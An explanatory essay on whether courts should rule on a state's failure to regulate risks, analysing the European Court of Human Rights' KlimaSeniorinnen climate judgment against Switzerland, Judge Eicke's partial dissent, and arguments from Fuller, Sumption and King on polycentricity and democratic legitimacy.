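# Should courts police state inaction on technological risk? Objections from justiciability and the separation of powers, from climate change to AI

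## What it means to ask a court to police state inaction

States control dangerous technologies and industries mostly through laws that parliaments pass and governments carry out. When such laws are missing or weak, people who fear the harm sometimes sue the state, arguing that it has broken the law by doing too little. The best-known cases concern climate change, but the argument extends to other risks that a legislature may leave unregulated, including those from advanced artificial intelligence. Opponents answer that these questions do not belong in court, or that judges who rule on them take decisions away from elected bodies. The dispute intensified on 9 April 2024, when the European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) that Switzerland had breached human rights by doing too little about climate change. The Court, in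 Strasbourg, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty.

### When there is no law to strike down

Courts in many democracies can set aside a law that conflicts with the constitution. The classic defence of that power comes from Hans Kelsen, the jurist behind the constitutional court that Austria created in 1920. *Constitutional Courts as Positive Legislators in Comparative Law* (Brewer-Carías, 2010) recounts that Kelsen conceded that annulling a statute is a little like passing one, but with a minus sign. However, a court that annuls a statute applies an existing text, the constitution, rather than freely inventing rules, so Kelsen called it a "negative legislator" and considered its task a legal one.

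This defence works less well against inaction. If parliament has passed no law, there is nothing to annul. If it has passed a weak one, annulling it makes matters worse. A court that struck down a statute requiring a 20% cut in emissions would leave no required cut at all. The court instead has to say what is missing, and the more exactly it does so, the closer it comes to writing the law itself.

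Constitutional lawyers call the problem legislative omission. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters, described it in a 2008 bulletin as a case where parliament had a duty to legislate and failed to pass the necessary acts, or left them incomplete. Only some countries let their constitutional court examine such gaps. Even these courts cannot fill a gap by creating a new act, though judges often partly fill it by reading existing statutes in line with the constitution. Brewer-Carías, who drew on reports from 31 countries, found that some courts go further. Some send the legislature non-binding directives, some issue binding orders, and a few act as provisional legislators.

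### The legal concepts

A question is *justiciable* if a court can and should decide it by applying law. Suppose a statute requires the government to cut emissions by a fifth. Whether the government did so is plainly justiciable, because the statute sets the standard. But a court could not properly decide whether parliament should have chosen two fifths instead, unless some higher law set a standard for that choice.

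The *separation of powers* is the division of authority among the legislature, executive and courts, which limits what each may decide. A court may order a ministry to collect a carbon tax that parliament has enacted, but it would exceed its authority by setting the rate of the tax.

Claimants usually look to human rights law for the higher yardstick. Human rights limit what a government may do to people, but they also give states *positive obligations*, which are duties to act to protect people. In January 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Focus On* (2025) factsheet on climate change, the Court found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to act against large-scale illegal waste dumping in Campania. Organised criminals did much of the dumping, but Italy had a duty to protect people from it.

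Two further principles govern how far the Court will go. *Subsidiarity* means that national authorities protect Convention rights first and the Court steps in second. The Court applied it in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states that it decided alongside the Swiss one. It refused to rule before national courts had had the opportunity to do so, explaining that it is not a court of first instance. The *margin of appreciation* is the discretion that the Court leaves to national authorities. It is ordinarily wide in environmental cases, so a state that neglects one measure in its own law may still meet its duty by other means.

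### Two different objections

Someone who says that judges should keep out of risk policy may mean that they would make it badly, or that they have no right to make it. People often confuse these two objections, which need different replies.

The first objection concerns *institutional competence*, a court's practical ability to find the facts, weigh the effects and supervise the remedy. Climate change is a hard test of that ability. The European Court of Human Rights has called it a polycentric issue, a problem whose parts are so connected that settling one changes all the others. Cutting emissions affects industry, energy, transport, housing, construction and agriculture. A court hears the parties to one case, so it is badly placed to see how a stricter rule on heating would affect rents, or what else the money might have bought.

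*Democratic legitimacy* is the authority that decision-makers have because they answer to voters. An objection on this ground would apply even if judges knew everything, because how much the present generation should give up to protect the next is partly a question of values. Voters who dislike a parliament's answer can elect another parliament, but they cannot replace a judge this way.

Lord Sumption, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave separate constitutional and institutional reasons for judicial deference in *Carlile*, a 2014 case about the Home Secretary's refusal to admit an Iranian dissident to Britain (Public Law for Everyone, *Human rights, proportionality and the judicial function*, 2014). On the constitutional reason, he accepted that nothing absolutely bars a court from an inquiry it needs to make to decide a human rights claim. Even so, review "stops short of transferring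 the effective decision-making power to the courts". The institutional reason is separate, because a court may have the power to decide a matter without being well equipped to decide it.

In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged both that national authorities have direct democratic legitimation and that they are in principle better placed than an international court to evaluate needs and conditions. Good evidence can partly answer the second point. The judges relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body of independent experts that reviews climate science for governments, and neither Switzerland nor any intervening state challenged its findings. Evidence does much less to answer the first point, because even a judge who understands the science perfectly is still unelected.

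### The KlimaSeniorinnen case

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of older Swiss women who campaign for climate protection. According to *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025), more than 1,000 women of pensionable age formed it in 2016, and by the time of the judgment it had over 2,000 members with an average age of 73. They based their case on the dangers of heat, submitting, for example, that older women accounted for nearly 90% of Switzerland's heat-related deaths in August 2018.

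On 25 November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss government and three federal bodies for a formal decision on their failure to act. They wanted measures to cut domestic emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The federal environment department rejected the request on 25 April 2017, reasoning that the women were asking for new legislation, which they could pursue through their political rights. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal on 27 November 2018, reasoning that climate change affects the whole population and that women over 75 had no sufficiently special connection to the matter.

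The Federal Supreme Court followed on 5 May 2020. It reasoned that the world would not pass the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" in the near future and that there was still time to act. It concluded that the alleged omissions did not yet affect the women's rights intensely enough, and that the women should pursue their proposals through democratic participation. No Swiss authority at any of these stages examined whether the country was doing enough.

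The women applied to the Court in Strasbourg on 26 November 2020. The case went to the Grand Chamber, the Court's 17-judge formation, on 26 April 2022 and was heard on 29 March 2023. Eight other governments sent written comments, most of them supporting Switzerland's argument that the Court should not turn the Convention into a mechanism for enforcing climate policy. The judges adopted the judgment on 14 February 2024, assessing Swiss legislation as it stood that day, and delivered it on 9 April.

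According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the judges found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, by sixteen votes to one, and unanimously found a violation of Article 6 § 1, the right of access to a court. Judge Tim Eicke, the one dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had created a new right. Only the association succeeded. The judges set an especially high threshold for individuals who complain about climate change, and they declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible.

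Swiss courts had treated the association's claim as political. In the unanimous part of its ruling, the European Court of Human Rights answered that such an action is not automatically "a political issue which the courts should not engage with". This finding covers only the carrying out of measures that Swiss law already required, and Article 6 gives nobody a right to a court that can override legislation.

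As of July 2025, this was still the only climate case in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Of the 22 climate applications the Court counted since 2020, it had rejected or struck out 16, and five were pending.

### What the Court required

The majority of the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 requires states to protect people effectively against the serious harm that climate change can do to their lives, health and general well-being. In paragraph 543, the court divided the margin of appreciation, which is the discretion it leaves to states, into two parts. States have a reduced margin over whether to combat climate change and what aims to set, because the threat is grave and they have already accepted the goal of carbon neutrality. They keep a wide margin over how to reach those aims.

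This split is a better answer to the competence objection than to the legitimacy objection. Choosing between a carbon tax and a building code takes detailed knowledge that judges lack, and the Court left that choice to states. It gave them less discretion over how far to cut emissions, which is the more political question. The Court justified this on the ground that states had agreed to the goal, but that justification works only if a government that accepts a goal in diplomacy also accepts that judges may hold it to that goal.

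Paragraph 550 turns the narrow part of the margin into a checklist. The Court asks whether the national authorities, taken together, have had due regard to the need to:

- set a timeline for reaching carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the same period (the total that the country may still emit), or quantify future emissions in some equivalent way;
- set intermediate targets and pathways that can in principle meet the overall goal in time;
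- provide evidence of whether they are meeting those targets;
- keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
- act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when devising and carrying out laws and measures.

The Court assesses the list as a whole, so one shortcoming does not necessarily put a state in breach. The list does not specify how large a carbon budget should be. The closest thing to a number elsewhere in the test is the time frame for net neutrality, which states should aim to reach within, in principle, the next three decades.

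Switzerland fell short on several items. Its statute required a 20% cut by 2020, although the government itself had concluded in 2009 that industrialised countries needed cuts of 25 to 40%. From 2013 to 2020, emissions averaged only about 11% below 1990 levels. Voters rejected a stronger law in a referendum in June 2021, and the stopgap that parliament then passed covered only the years to 2024. A new Climate Act, which voters approved in June 2023, set intermediate targets only from 2031, so there were none for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland also had no carbon budget. The government argued that there was no established method for calculating one, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already rejected that argument.

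The lost referendum raises a legitimacy concern because the electorate had rejected the law, rather than a ministry failing to act. The judges noted the government's explanation that voters had objected to the proposed means and not to the goal. They added that a gap in the law existed regardless of how Switzerland organises its law-making.

#### Causation

The applicants themselves put Switzerland's share of global cumulative carbon dioxide emissions at 0.18%, which raises the question of whether anything the state failed to do could have caused a heatwave in Geneva. *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and others v. Switzerland* (Bähr, 2024), a summary of the case by the association's lead lawyer, sets out the four links that the Court examined: from emissions to climate change, from climate change to human rights, from a state's omissions to harm to particular people, and from the worldwide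 harm to one state's share of responsibility. The judges could rely on the science and its wide acceptance by governments for the first two links, but the last two were harder.

The "but for" test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. No claimant could pass it here, since the heatwaves would still have come if Switzerland had stopped emitting altogether. The European Court of Human Rights instead held that it is enough that the state failed to take a reasonable step that would have had a "real prospect" of changing the result or making the harm less severe. This rule comes from earlier cases on positive obligations, including *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), which concerned a schoolgirl whom a teacher had sexually abused. A state also cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to other emitters, because each is responsible for its own share.

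The "real prospect" test matters for any complaint about inaction because nobody can observe what a law that was never passed would have achieved. A court that required proof of this would hardly ever find a state at fault. The drawback of the looser test is that a state can be liable for harm that it could only have made slightly less likely or less severe.

#### The order

Article 46 of the Convention obliges states to abide by judgments against them. Normally the state chooses how to comply, and the Committee of Ministers, the body of Council of Europe member governments, supervises. The applicants asked the Court to indicate the result Switzerland should reach, an emissions cut of at least 40% by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, without specifying the measures. Switzerland opposed any such indication, citing subsidiarity and the separation of powers.

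The European Court of Human Rights came close to the Swiss position. It explained in paragraph 657 that it was "unable to be detailed or prescriptive" because the issues were complex, and that Switzerland, with the assistance of the Committee of Ministers, was better placed to assess what to do. The Court awarded the association €80,000 in costs but set no percentage and no deadline, whereas in the Campania waste case it gave Italy two years and indicated specific measures. Wewerinke-Singh argues that the judgment raises less concern about the separation of powers because the Court did not dictate an emissions target. The lack of a target also leaves open what counts as compliance, a question that passed to the Committee. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee found implementation still insufficient and asked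 Switzerland for a further report in 2026.

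## Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge on the Grand Chamber, attached a 70-paragraph opinion to the Swiss judgment. He called it "partly concurring, partly dissenting" because he agreed that Switzerland had denied access to a court but disagreed with most of the rest. In § 2 he described the disagreement as a fundamental one about the role of the Strasbourg Court within the Convention system and, more generally, of any court faced with climate change. Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog on the Court's case law, predicted that the judgment would draw criticism and noted that Eicke had already set out some of the counter-arguments.

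### What Eicke accepted

Eicke did not doubt the science or the danger. He wrote in § 5 that every tenth of a degree of warming adds to the damage and that many of the necessary steps are already overdue. His objection concerned only the role the Court could play "at this point in time".

Eicke also voted with the majority on Article 6, the right of access to a court. The majority upheld this complaint only for the association, but he would also have upheld it for the four individual women, because Switzerland had never disputed that they could complain about the Swiss courts' refusal to hear them (§§ 22–26, 57–58). He agreed with the majority that Article 6 does not cover demands for new legislation (§ 53).

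Judge Eicke would have had the Court rule that Swiss judges must examine whether the authorities were carrying out existing climate law. The Court would not have decided whether that law was good enough. He thought this limited ruling, with at most a procedural finding under Article 8, would already have achieved much (§ 68).

### A right that the states had left out

The Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and reads it in the light of present conditions, not only those of 1950. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation. The Court has used it to apply the right to private life, which was written before mobile phones existed, to the secret interception of mobile calls.

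Eicke accepted evolutive interpretation but argued that it has a limit, which he took from *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), a case about the Irish ban on divorce. The Court held there that judges cannot use the method to derive a right that the treaty did not originally contain, particularly where the states deliberately left that right out (§ 18).

He then argued that the states had done that with the environment. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians, had repeatedly asked governments to give the Court express powers in this field, for example through a protocol (an additional treaty). Eicke cited its recommendations of 1999, 2003, 2009 and 2021, none of which governments had agreed to (§ 10). He conceded that the drafters of 1950 may never have considered the question, but thought the later refusals made the gap deliberate (§ 19).

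Eicke made a related argument from the Paris Agreement. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding and specific targets for some countries, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each state set its own contribution, and Eicke saw this shift as intentional (§ 14). He quoted Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had said that the agreement depends on states trusting one another to act (§ 9). The Swiss government had similarly told the Court that the parties had decided against a binding mechanism to control their commitments. Governments have a reason to promise less if they learn that a court may later enforce promises they made on those terms.

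The best reply to the dissent is that the Court applied an old right to new facts. Governments had declined to adopt a right to a clean and healthy environment as such. The majority repeated that the Convention contains no such right and that a claimant must show a harmful effect on people, not just a general decline in the environment (§§ 445–446). The Court had been hearing pollution complaints under Article 8 since at least the 1990s. It had already held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private industry, and that the duty to regulate covers risks as well as harm that has already happened (§ 435).

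Wewerinke-Singh, who intervened in the case in support of stronger duties, summarises Eicke in a way that makes this reply look more complete than it is. She reports him as saying that the majority had in effect created a right to a clean and healthy environment. In §§ 4 and 65, he actually says that they created a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change, along with a new duty to regulate. A defender of the judgment therefore cannot answer him just by pointing out that the Court recognised no general environmental right, and has to show that the older pollution cases extend to global warming. Wewerinke-Singh also attributes the phrase "judicial legislation" to Eicke, but it does not appear in his opinion. The nearest wording is "law making rather than interpretation" (§ 44), which concerns the standing of associations.

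The majority and Judge Eicke agreed that the earlier pollution cases do not fit climate change neatly. Those cases involved a specific source, such as a factory or a waste dump, and identifiable people living near it. The majority accepted that greenhouse gases are different and that transferring the old rules directly would be wrong (§§ 415–422), so it adapted them. Eicke thought the difference was a reason not to extend them to climate change.

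One of Eicke's arguments for stopping is weak. In *Jugheli v. Georgia* (2017), the Court said that Article 8 does not cover harm that is negligible compared with the ordinary environmental hazards of city life. Eicke argued that the effects of climate change have become such hazards (§ 64). But the *Jugheli* rule excludes only trivial harm, and a deadly heatwave is not trivial just because it affects the whole city.

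Judge Eicke's objection to the content of the duty was stronger. Even if Article 8 does protect people from climate harm, the older cases do not require a state to reach net neutrality within about three decades or to draw up a carbon budget. The majority took these requirements from climate science and from states' commitments in other treaties, while accepting that the Court has no authority to enforce those treaties (§ 454). The idea of old rights and new facts therefore explains why Switzerland had some duty to act much better than it explains why the duty had this particular content.

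Eicke also complained that the new duty covered "embedded emissions", those from producing the goods a country imports (§ 4). Bähr (2025), the association's lawyer, cites that paragraph and one from the judgment to support the view that Switzerland must count such emissions.

### Who may complain

Thirty of the opinion's seventy paragraphs concern who may bring a case (§§ 22–51). Under Article 34 of the Convention, an applicant, whether a person or an organisation, must be a victim of the alleged violation. This rules out an *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. An association cannot suffer from heat, so under the Court's earlier cases it could not bring the complaint as a victim itself, though it could represent affected members as a lawyer represents clients (§ 33).

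The majority held that the four women had not shown severe enough effects. It then allowed their association to complain on behalf of its members and other affected people, none of whom had to qualify as victims. Eicke called this the "worst of both worlds" (§ 41). He accepted that the Court can relax the victim rule where an important right would otherwise go unprotected. But the majority had turned the women away for lack of evidence, which implies that somebody with better evidence could succeed and that no exception was needed. In his view, the majority had created the public-interest claim it said it wanted to avoid (§ 45).

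A critic writing on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, agrees with Eicke here and calls the change a "revolutionary leap" with no basis in the Convention's text or earlier cases. This goes too far, because in *Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), which Eicke cited, the Court let an organisation act for a man who had died without authorising it to do so. However, that case involved one identifiable victim, while the climate association speaks for an indefinite number of people.

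The majority also had the separation of powers in mind when it chose to hear associations but turn away most individuals. It wanted to limit who could claim to be a victim of climate change, so that people could not use the courts as a general route to changing policy, but not so strictly that even obvious failures by a government would escape review.

Eicke was closer to this position than his tone suggests. He wrote that an exception might be permissible if the Court accepted that no individual is ever likely to meet the victim test in a case about cutting emissions, and he thought the Court had to accept this (§ 40). He still held that the wording of Article 34 does not allow the exception the majority made (§ 44).

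The Court has since kept the exception narrow. Wewerinke-Singh recounts that in the Campania waste case of January 2025, the Court refused to extend the relaxed rule to associations complaining about toxic dumping, because it had justified the rule by the special features of climate change. This makes a flood of public-interest claims less likely, but it also exposes the Court to a charge of inconsistency, since critics point out that pollution can also affect other countries and future generations.

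Eicke also raised a practical difficulty. Many countries do not let associations bring such cases in their own courts. If an association from one of these countries can go to Strasbourg, the Court has to examine the evidence without a national judgment to work from, which he considered it generally ill equipped to do (§§ 47–50). The Court did this in the Swiss case, although it refused to act as a court of first instance in *Duarte Agostinho*. The two results are consistent in one respect, because the Swiss association had asked its own courts for a ruling and the Portuguese applicants had not.

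### The Swiss votes of 2021 and 2023

Eicke based his argument about democracy on the Court's own judgment in *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a case about night flights at Heathrow airport. The Court said there that national policy-makers deserve special weight on general policy questions where opinions in a democracy may reasonably differ widely. Eicke concluded that courts come second to elected bodies when a social or economic question requires balancing competing interests, including those of people who are not before the court (§ 20).

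Eicke then discussed the June 2021 referendum, in which voters rejected a law to halve emissions by 2030 (§ 21). The Court relied partly on the resulting gap in the legislation to find a violation. Eicke wrote that judges need to take great care not to be seen as relying on the will of the people as a ground for condemning the state.

This case is harder for the Court than one about a passive parliament. When a parliament neglects a problem because of inertia or lobbying, a court that pushes it to act may be doing what most voters want.

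Defenders of the judgment can point to a second vote, which § 21 does not mention. On 18 June 2023, voters approved the Climate Act, which sets a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and a 75% cut by 2040. The government attributed the result of the first vote to worries about the cost of living, especially the price of petrol, so its next proposal ruled out new taxes. On this account, voters supported the goal but rejected one way of reaching it, which fits the Court's own distinction between goals and means.

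The 2023 vote does not cover everything the Court required, though. The Climate Act left the concrete measures for later, and only the rejected law would have set a target for 2030. So Swiss voters never approved the interim target whose absence the Court criticised. A voter can consistently want net zero by 2050 and oppose steep cuts before 2030. The majority answered that waiting places a disproportionate burden on future generations (§ 549), but voters also disagree about how to share a burden between generations.

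A more basic problem with relying on the second vote is that the majority's finding did not depend on it. The majority counted the gap in the law regardless of the vote that had caused it (§ 561), and the same reasoning would have applied if voters had rejected the Climate Act too. The 2023 vote makes this judgment easier to defend, but it does not settle what a court should do when voters reject the goal itself.

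The majority judges did address that question in general terms. They wrote that democracy requires respect for the rule of law as well as the will of the majority (§ 412). They added that short-term interests may prevail because future generations will bear much of the burden but cannot take part in today's decisions (§ 420). Eicke also wanted fairness between generations, but he found nothing in the Convention that lets a court enforce duties on behalf of people who are not before it and may not yet exist (§ 42).

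The legal scholar Christina Eckes defends the judgment on democratic grounds. In *“It’s the democracy, stupid!” in defence of KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025), she concedes that there is at least an apparent tension when a few litigants ask a few unelected judges to limit what a majority can decide, but argues that the Court was mainly trying to protect a robust democratic process. Her companion article, *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism* (2025), gives three examples: wider standing for associations, less discretion over climate goals and the duty to quantify a state's fair share of emissions cuts.

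The last example is persuasive. If a government has to publish the total it plans to emit, voters can judge it by that total, and it can still choose the number. Reducing discretion over goals is different, because it removes options that a parliament would otherwise have. That may be justified, but because it leaves voters with less to decide, the justification has to come from the rights of the people climate change harms.

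### Twenty-one experts

Eicke argued that the Court lacked technical competence and that detailed work with scientific evidence was not part of its normal practice (§ 11). He gave the example of a United Nations team that was due to review Switzerland's latest climate report, which was 297 pages long, between 29 January and 2 February 2024, shortly before the judges adopted their judgment. The team that reviewed an earlier Swiss submission had 21 experts from different countries, including specialists in energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and waste (§ 12). Eicke wrote that neither the Court nor the Committee of Ministers could carry out anything close to such a review (§ 13).

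The majority's defence is that they asked only whether Switzerland had a legal framework with certain parts, rather than attempting such a review. They found that some parts, such as a carbon budget, were missing. A judge can establish this by reading the legislation and the government's submissions. Checking whether a company has filed its accounts takes much less expertise than auditing them. The parties also disagreed about several studies that rated Swiss climate policy as inadequate, but the Court found it unnecessary to resolve that disagreement (§ 557).

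In this case the defence mostly works, although one paragraph of the judgment comes close to an audit. The association had estimated that, if everyone in the world received an equal share of the remaining emissions, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. On its planned path, Switzerland would use this up by around 2034. The Court cited this estimate and wrote that Swiss policy allowed more emissions than even this method would permit (§ 569). But it based its conclusion on Switzerland's failure to set any figure for its remaining emissions, not on the emissions being too high (§§ 572–573).

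The difficulty will come with a state that has all the required parts but sets a very generous carbon budget. If judges accept any number, states can formally meet the duty without changing anything, but judging whether the number is low enough takes the expertise that Eicke said judges lack. The Court's list already points towards judging the number, because it includes whether states keep their targets up to date on the best available evidence. Eicke singled out this item as one that the Court was "ill-equipped and ill-suited" to assess (§ 67). His objection therefore has less force against the Swiss judgment than against the cases that may follow it.

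### Less deference on a harder question

The Court had previously been cautious about technical policy. In *Powell and Rayner v. the United Kingdom* (1990), a case about aircraft noise, it called the subject a "difficult social and technical sphere" and left the authorities wide discretion. *Hatton* took a similar approach. Eicke pointed out that climate policy is far more complex than airport noise, yet the majority gave states less discretion over the goals of climate policy than the Court had given them over flights (§ 66). If complexity is a reason for judges to hold back, it seems the majority should have given states more discretion over those goals.

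The majority answered by separating goals from means. They left states a wide margin of appreciation over means, where most of the complexity lies, and a narrower one over goals. They justified the narrower margin by the agreed goal of carbon neutrality, the risk of irreversible harm, and states' poor record of acting (§§ 542–543). Holding a government to an agreed objective is different from choosing the objective for it, and there was no comparable agreement on how many aircraft should fly over west London at night.

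Eicke thought that this general consensus was "wholly inadequate" to explain such a change of approach (§ 67). He had a point about the interim targets. States widely agree on reaching neutrality by around mid-century, but they agree much less on how far each country should have got by 2030, which determines who pays and when. The majority treated interim targets as part of the goals, where states have less discretion (§ 549). The agreement that justifies strict review is therefore weakest for the near-term targets, which are the ones that affect current policy.

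### Delay and distraction

Everyone in the case agreed that climate change is urgent, but Eicke doubted that proceedings in Strasbourg could help, because they are slow. By the time the Court rules on a law, the state has often replaced it (§ 15). His example was *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which the Court ruled on surveillance legislation that had since changed. In the Swiss case, more than seven years passed between the women's first request and the judgment, and Swiss climate legislation changed in that time.

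He also feared that litigation would do harm. Officials who should be designing climate measures would have to assess what the new duty required, defend their measures in court, and then go through a long and uncertain process of supervision (§ 69). The Committee of Ministers, which would supervise them, consists of representatives of the same states on which the Court had just imposed the duty, and the judgment gave it little guidance. Campaigners might also put false hope in the courts. Eicke concluded that the majority may have achieved "exactly the opposite effect" to the one they intended (§ 70).

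The Court dealt with the first problem by assessing Swiss law as it stood in February 2024 rather than in May 2020, when the Swiss courts had finished with the case. This kept the ruling up to date, but no Swiss court had considered the later laws, and the government objected on this ground. When the Court reviews more recent law, it can rely less on national judges having considered it first.

The Swiss authorities also caused part of the delay, because they had the case for about three and a half years without ruling on whether climate policy was adequate. A country whose courts hear such claims promptly could avoid much of this delay. Eicke's preferred outcome, a finding that only Article 6 had been breached, would not have been quick either. The women would have had to start again in Switzerland, where they could have challenged only the implementation of existing law.

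Judge Eicke's claim about distraction is a prediction, and the early Swiss evidence is a poor test of it. According to Wewerinke-Singh, a revised CO2 Act that aims to halve emissions by 2030 took effect on 1 January 2025. But the government had begun consulting on this revision in December 2021, well before the judgment. The new law therefore does not show that the ruling sped up the revision or that the litigation delayed it.

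### Which arguments would also bind a national court

Much of the opinion is specific to the Strasbourg Court. The argument about deliberately omitted rights depends on the Convention being a treaty, whose authority comes from what states agreed to. A national court may have a different text to apply, such as the constitutional provision Eicke mentioned, Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law (§ 42). The Convention has no such provision. If governments adopted an environmental protocol, the argument about omitted rights would largely disappear, but his concerns about expertise and delay would remain.

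The same is true of his points about Article 34 and the Committee of Ministers, and of his worry that the Court enforces one minimum standard for all its member states, while the climate treaties call for different efforts from different countries (§ 14). The majority replied in part that every state must have a plan but may define its own path to neutrality (§ 547). A national court does not face this problem, because it deals with one country. Eicke also noted that the Convention allows states to protect rights more strongly at home than the Court requires (§ 20).

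Judge Eicke's argument about democracy applies to any court. He wrote that subsidiarity between Strasbourg and the states corresponds, though not exactly, to the separation of powers within a state, and that "the courts more generally" should come second to elected bodies on these questions (§ 20). The argument weighs more heavily against an international court, because a parliament has more difficulty overriding its rulings when voters dislike them. A parliament can usually reverse a national court's reading of a statute by passing another statute, and it can sometimes amend the constitution, but it would need the agreement of the other member states to change the Convention.

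National judges also face problems of competence and delay, but usually less severe ones. They know the country's laws and institutions, many of them can appoint experts and question witnesses, and they can hear a case years before it could reach Strasbourg. They would still face the problem of the generous carbon budget. A Swiss judge who had to decide whether a legally valid target was low enough would need much the same scientific help as a judge in Strasbourg, and the question had already divided Swiss voters.

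## Scholarly arguments that courts should not set risk policy

Legal theorists have long shared Judge Eicke's doubts about courts' expertise and democratic legitimacy. Lon Fuller argued that trials suit only certain kinds of problem, and Jeremy Waldron argued that elected legislatures should settle disagreements about rights. Stephen Breyer and Adrian Vermeule wrote about how officials and judges should handle uncertain hazards. None of them was writing mainly about a state's failure to legislate, so how far their arguments apply to such failures is an open question.

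### Fuller on problems with many centres

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, asked which tasks are inherently unsuited to courts. The article began as a paper that he circulated at Harvard Law School in 1957, and he distributed it widely before the *Harvard Law Review* published it in 1978. *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994) notes the earlier article's influence in England and North America.

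Fuller started from how people take part in decisions. They vote in elections, bargain over contracts, and present evidence and reasoned arguments in court. A court's decision must itself stand up to reason. A task is therefore unsuited to courts if the people it affects cannot usefully argue about it this way.

He called such tasks polycentric, or many-centred, a term he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without specifying which museum should get which painting. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less, so neither museum can argue about one painting without arguing about all of them.

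Fuller also imagined courts setting every wage and price. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the proper price of many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and each of those changes would have further effects. Courts would be too slow for this, but Fuller thought it a more fundamental difficulty that a court could not know whom to hear until it had nearly decided, because a rise of three cents a pound may affect different people from a rise of four. The main problem is that each decision affects the others, not that many people are involved. Fuller thought it equally unwise to hold a trial to assign the eleven players of a football team to their positions, because moving one player changes the best place for the others.

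His example of a railway crossing comes closest to a claim about inaction. A court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at the crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is no different from the rest, the ruling in effect requires underpasses along the whole line. Building them might kill more people, through blasting accidents for example, than relying on warning signs would. The court has no good way to find out whether it would from a lawsuit by one injured person.

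The Swiss women's claim avoided part of this difficulty because it challenged the national framework as a whole rather than one part of it. But the judges did not hear from the tenants, farmers and drivers who would bear much of the cost. The Swiss government could raise those people's interests, but only as part of defending its own record.

Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for solving strongly polycentric problems. Climate policy normally involves something like both, since ministries draw up plans and political parties bargain over them.

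### Sumption on climate policy

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, called climate change a classic polycentric issue in *The Times* on 14 April 2024, five days after the Swiss judgment. He agreed that action was urgent, but wrote that governments also have to consider people who need to heat their homes and get to work, many of them on very tight budgets. In evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *The European Court of Human Rights and climate change* (2024), he described "a polycentric problem that has been given a unicentric answer".

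In *Strasbourg's absurd climate ruling will see environmental policy annexed by the courts*, Ekins (2024) made the same argument and added that a court does not avoid the problem by telling a state to act without saying how. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* calls this the "sceptical" view of human rights law and finds it in judgments from Britain and the United States.

An exchange at the parliamentary hearing illustrates Fuller's concern. Caroline Johnson, a member of the committee, suggested that Switzerland could have protected the women by installing air conditioning or by pressing larger emitters abroad. She thought that cutting Switzerland's own emissions would probably help them least, because the country is so small. Jessica Simor, a barrister who had acted for the women, replied that their complaint was about emissions, so the Court was not dealing with a failure to install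 air conditioning. Courts do work this way, but a ministry deciding how to protect people from heat would have compared all three options. The Court did say that adaptation cannot be enough without cuts in emissions, but it did not have to consider how a government should divide its money between the two.

Lord Sumption overstated how much the Court had decided. He told the committee that paragraphs 538 and 539 of the judgment oblige states to create a comprehensive licensing scheme for activities that emit greenhouse gases. The Court has used the same wording about licensing for dangerous activities since *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip. The finding against Switzerland did not depend on that wording. Nikki Reisch, of the Center for International Environmental Law, also pointed out to the committee that the Court had not dictated where or how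 Switzerland should cut emissions.

His argument about timing was stronger, though he exaggerated in claiming that states now have virtually no discretion over targets and deadlines. The compromises he described are hardest for near-term targets.

Lord Sumption also said that states have to "carry their people with them", which is an argument about democratic legitimacy rather than competence.

### King's reply

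Jeff King, a public lawyer at University College London, answered the argument from polycentricity in "The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity" (2008). He argued that polycentric problems are everywhere in adjudication, and used tax law as an example. If a court rules that a certain kind of payment counts as income, the ruling may change how much the state collects, how companies pay their staff and how officials read related rules. Most of the people it affects are not in court. Yet judges decide tax cases all the time, and hardly anyone says they should not. King concluded that polycentricity is only a matter of degree, so calling an issue polycentric does not show that a court must stay out of it.

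Fuller had conceded this. He wrote that almost every case has polycentric elements, and that the question is when they predominate. He also thought courts can cope with some of them by treating precedents flexibly and adjusting the law as unforeseen effects appear. King's reply therefore works best against people who treat any polycentricity as decisive. It does not defeat Fuller's own argument, but anyone who relies on that argument has to show that climate policy is too polycentric for courts, not just that it is polycentric.

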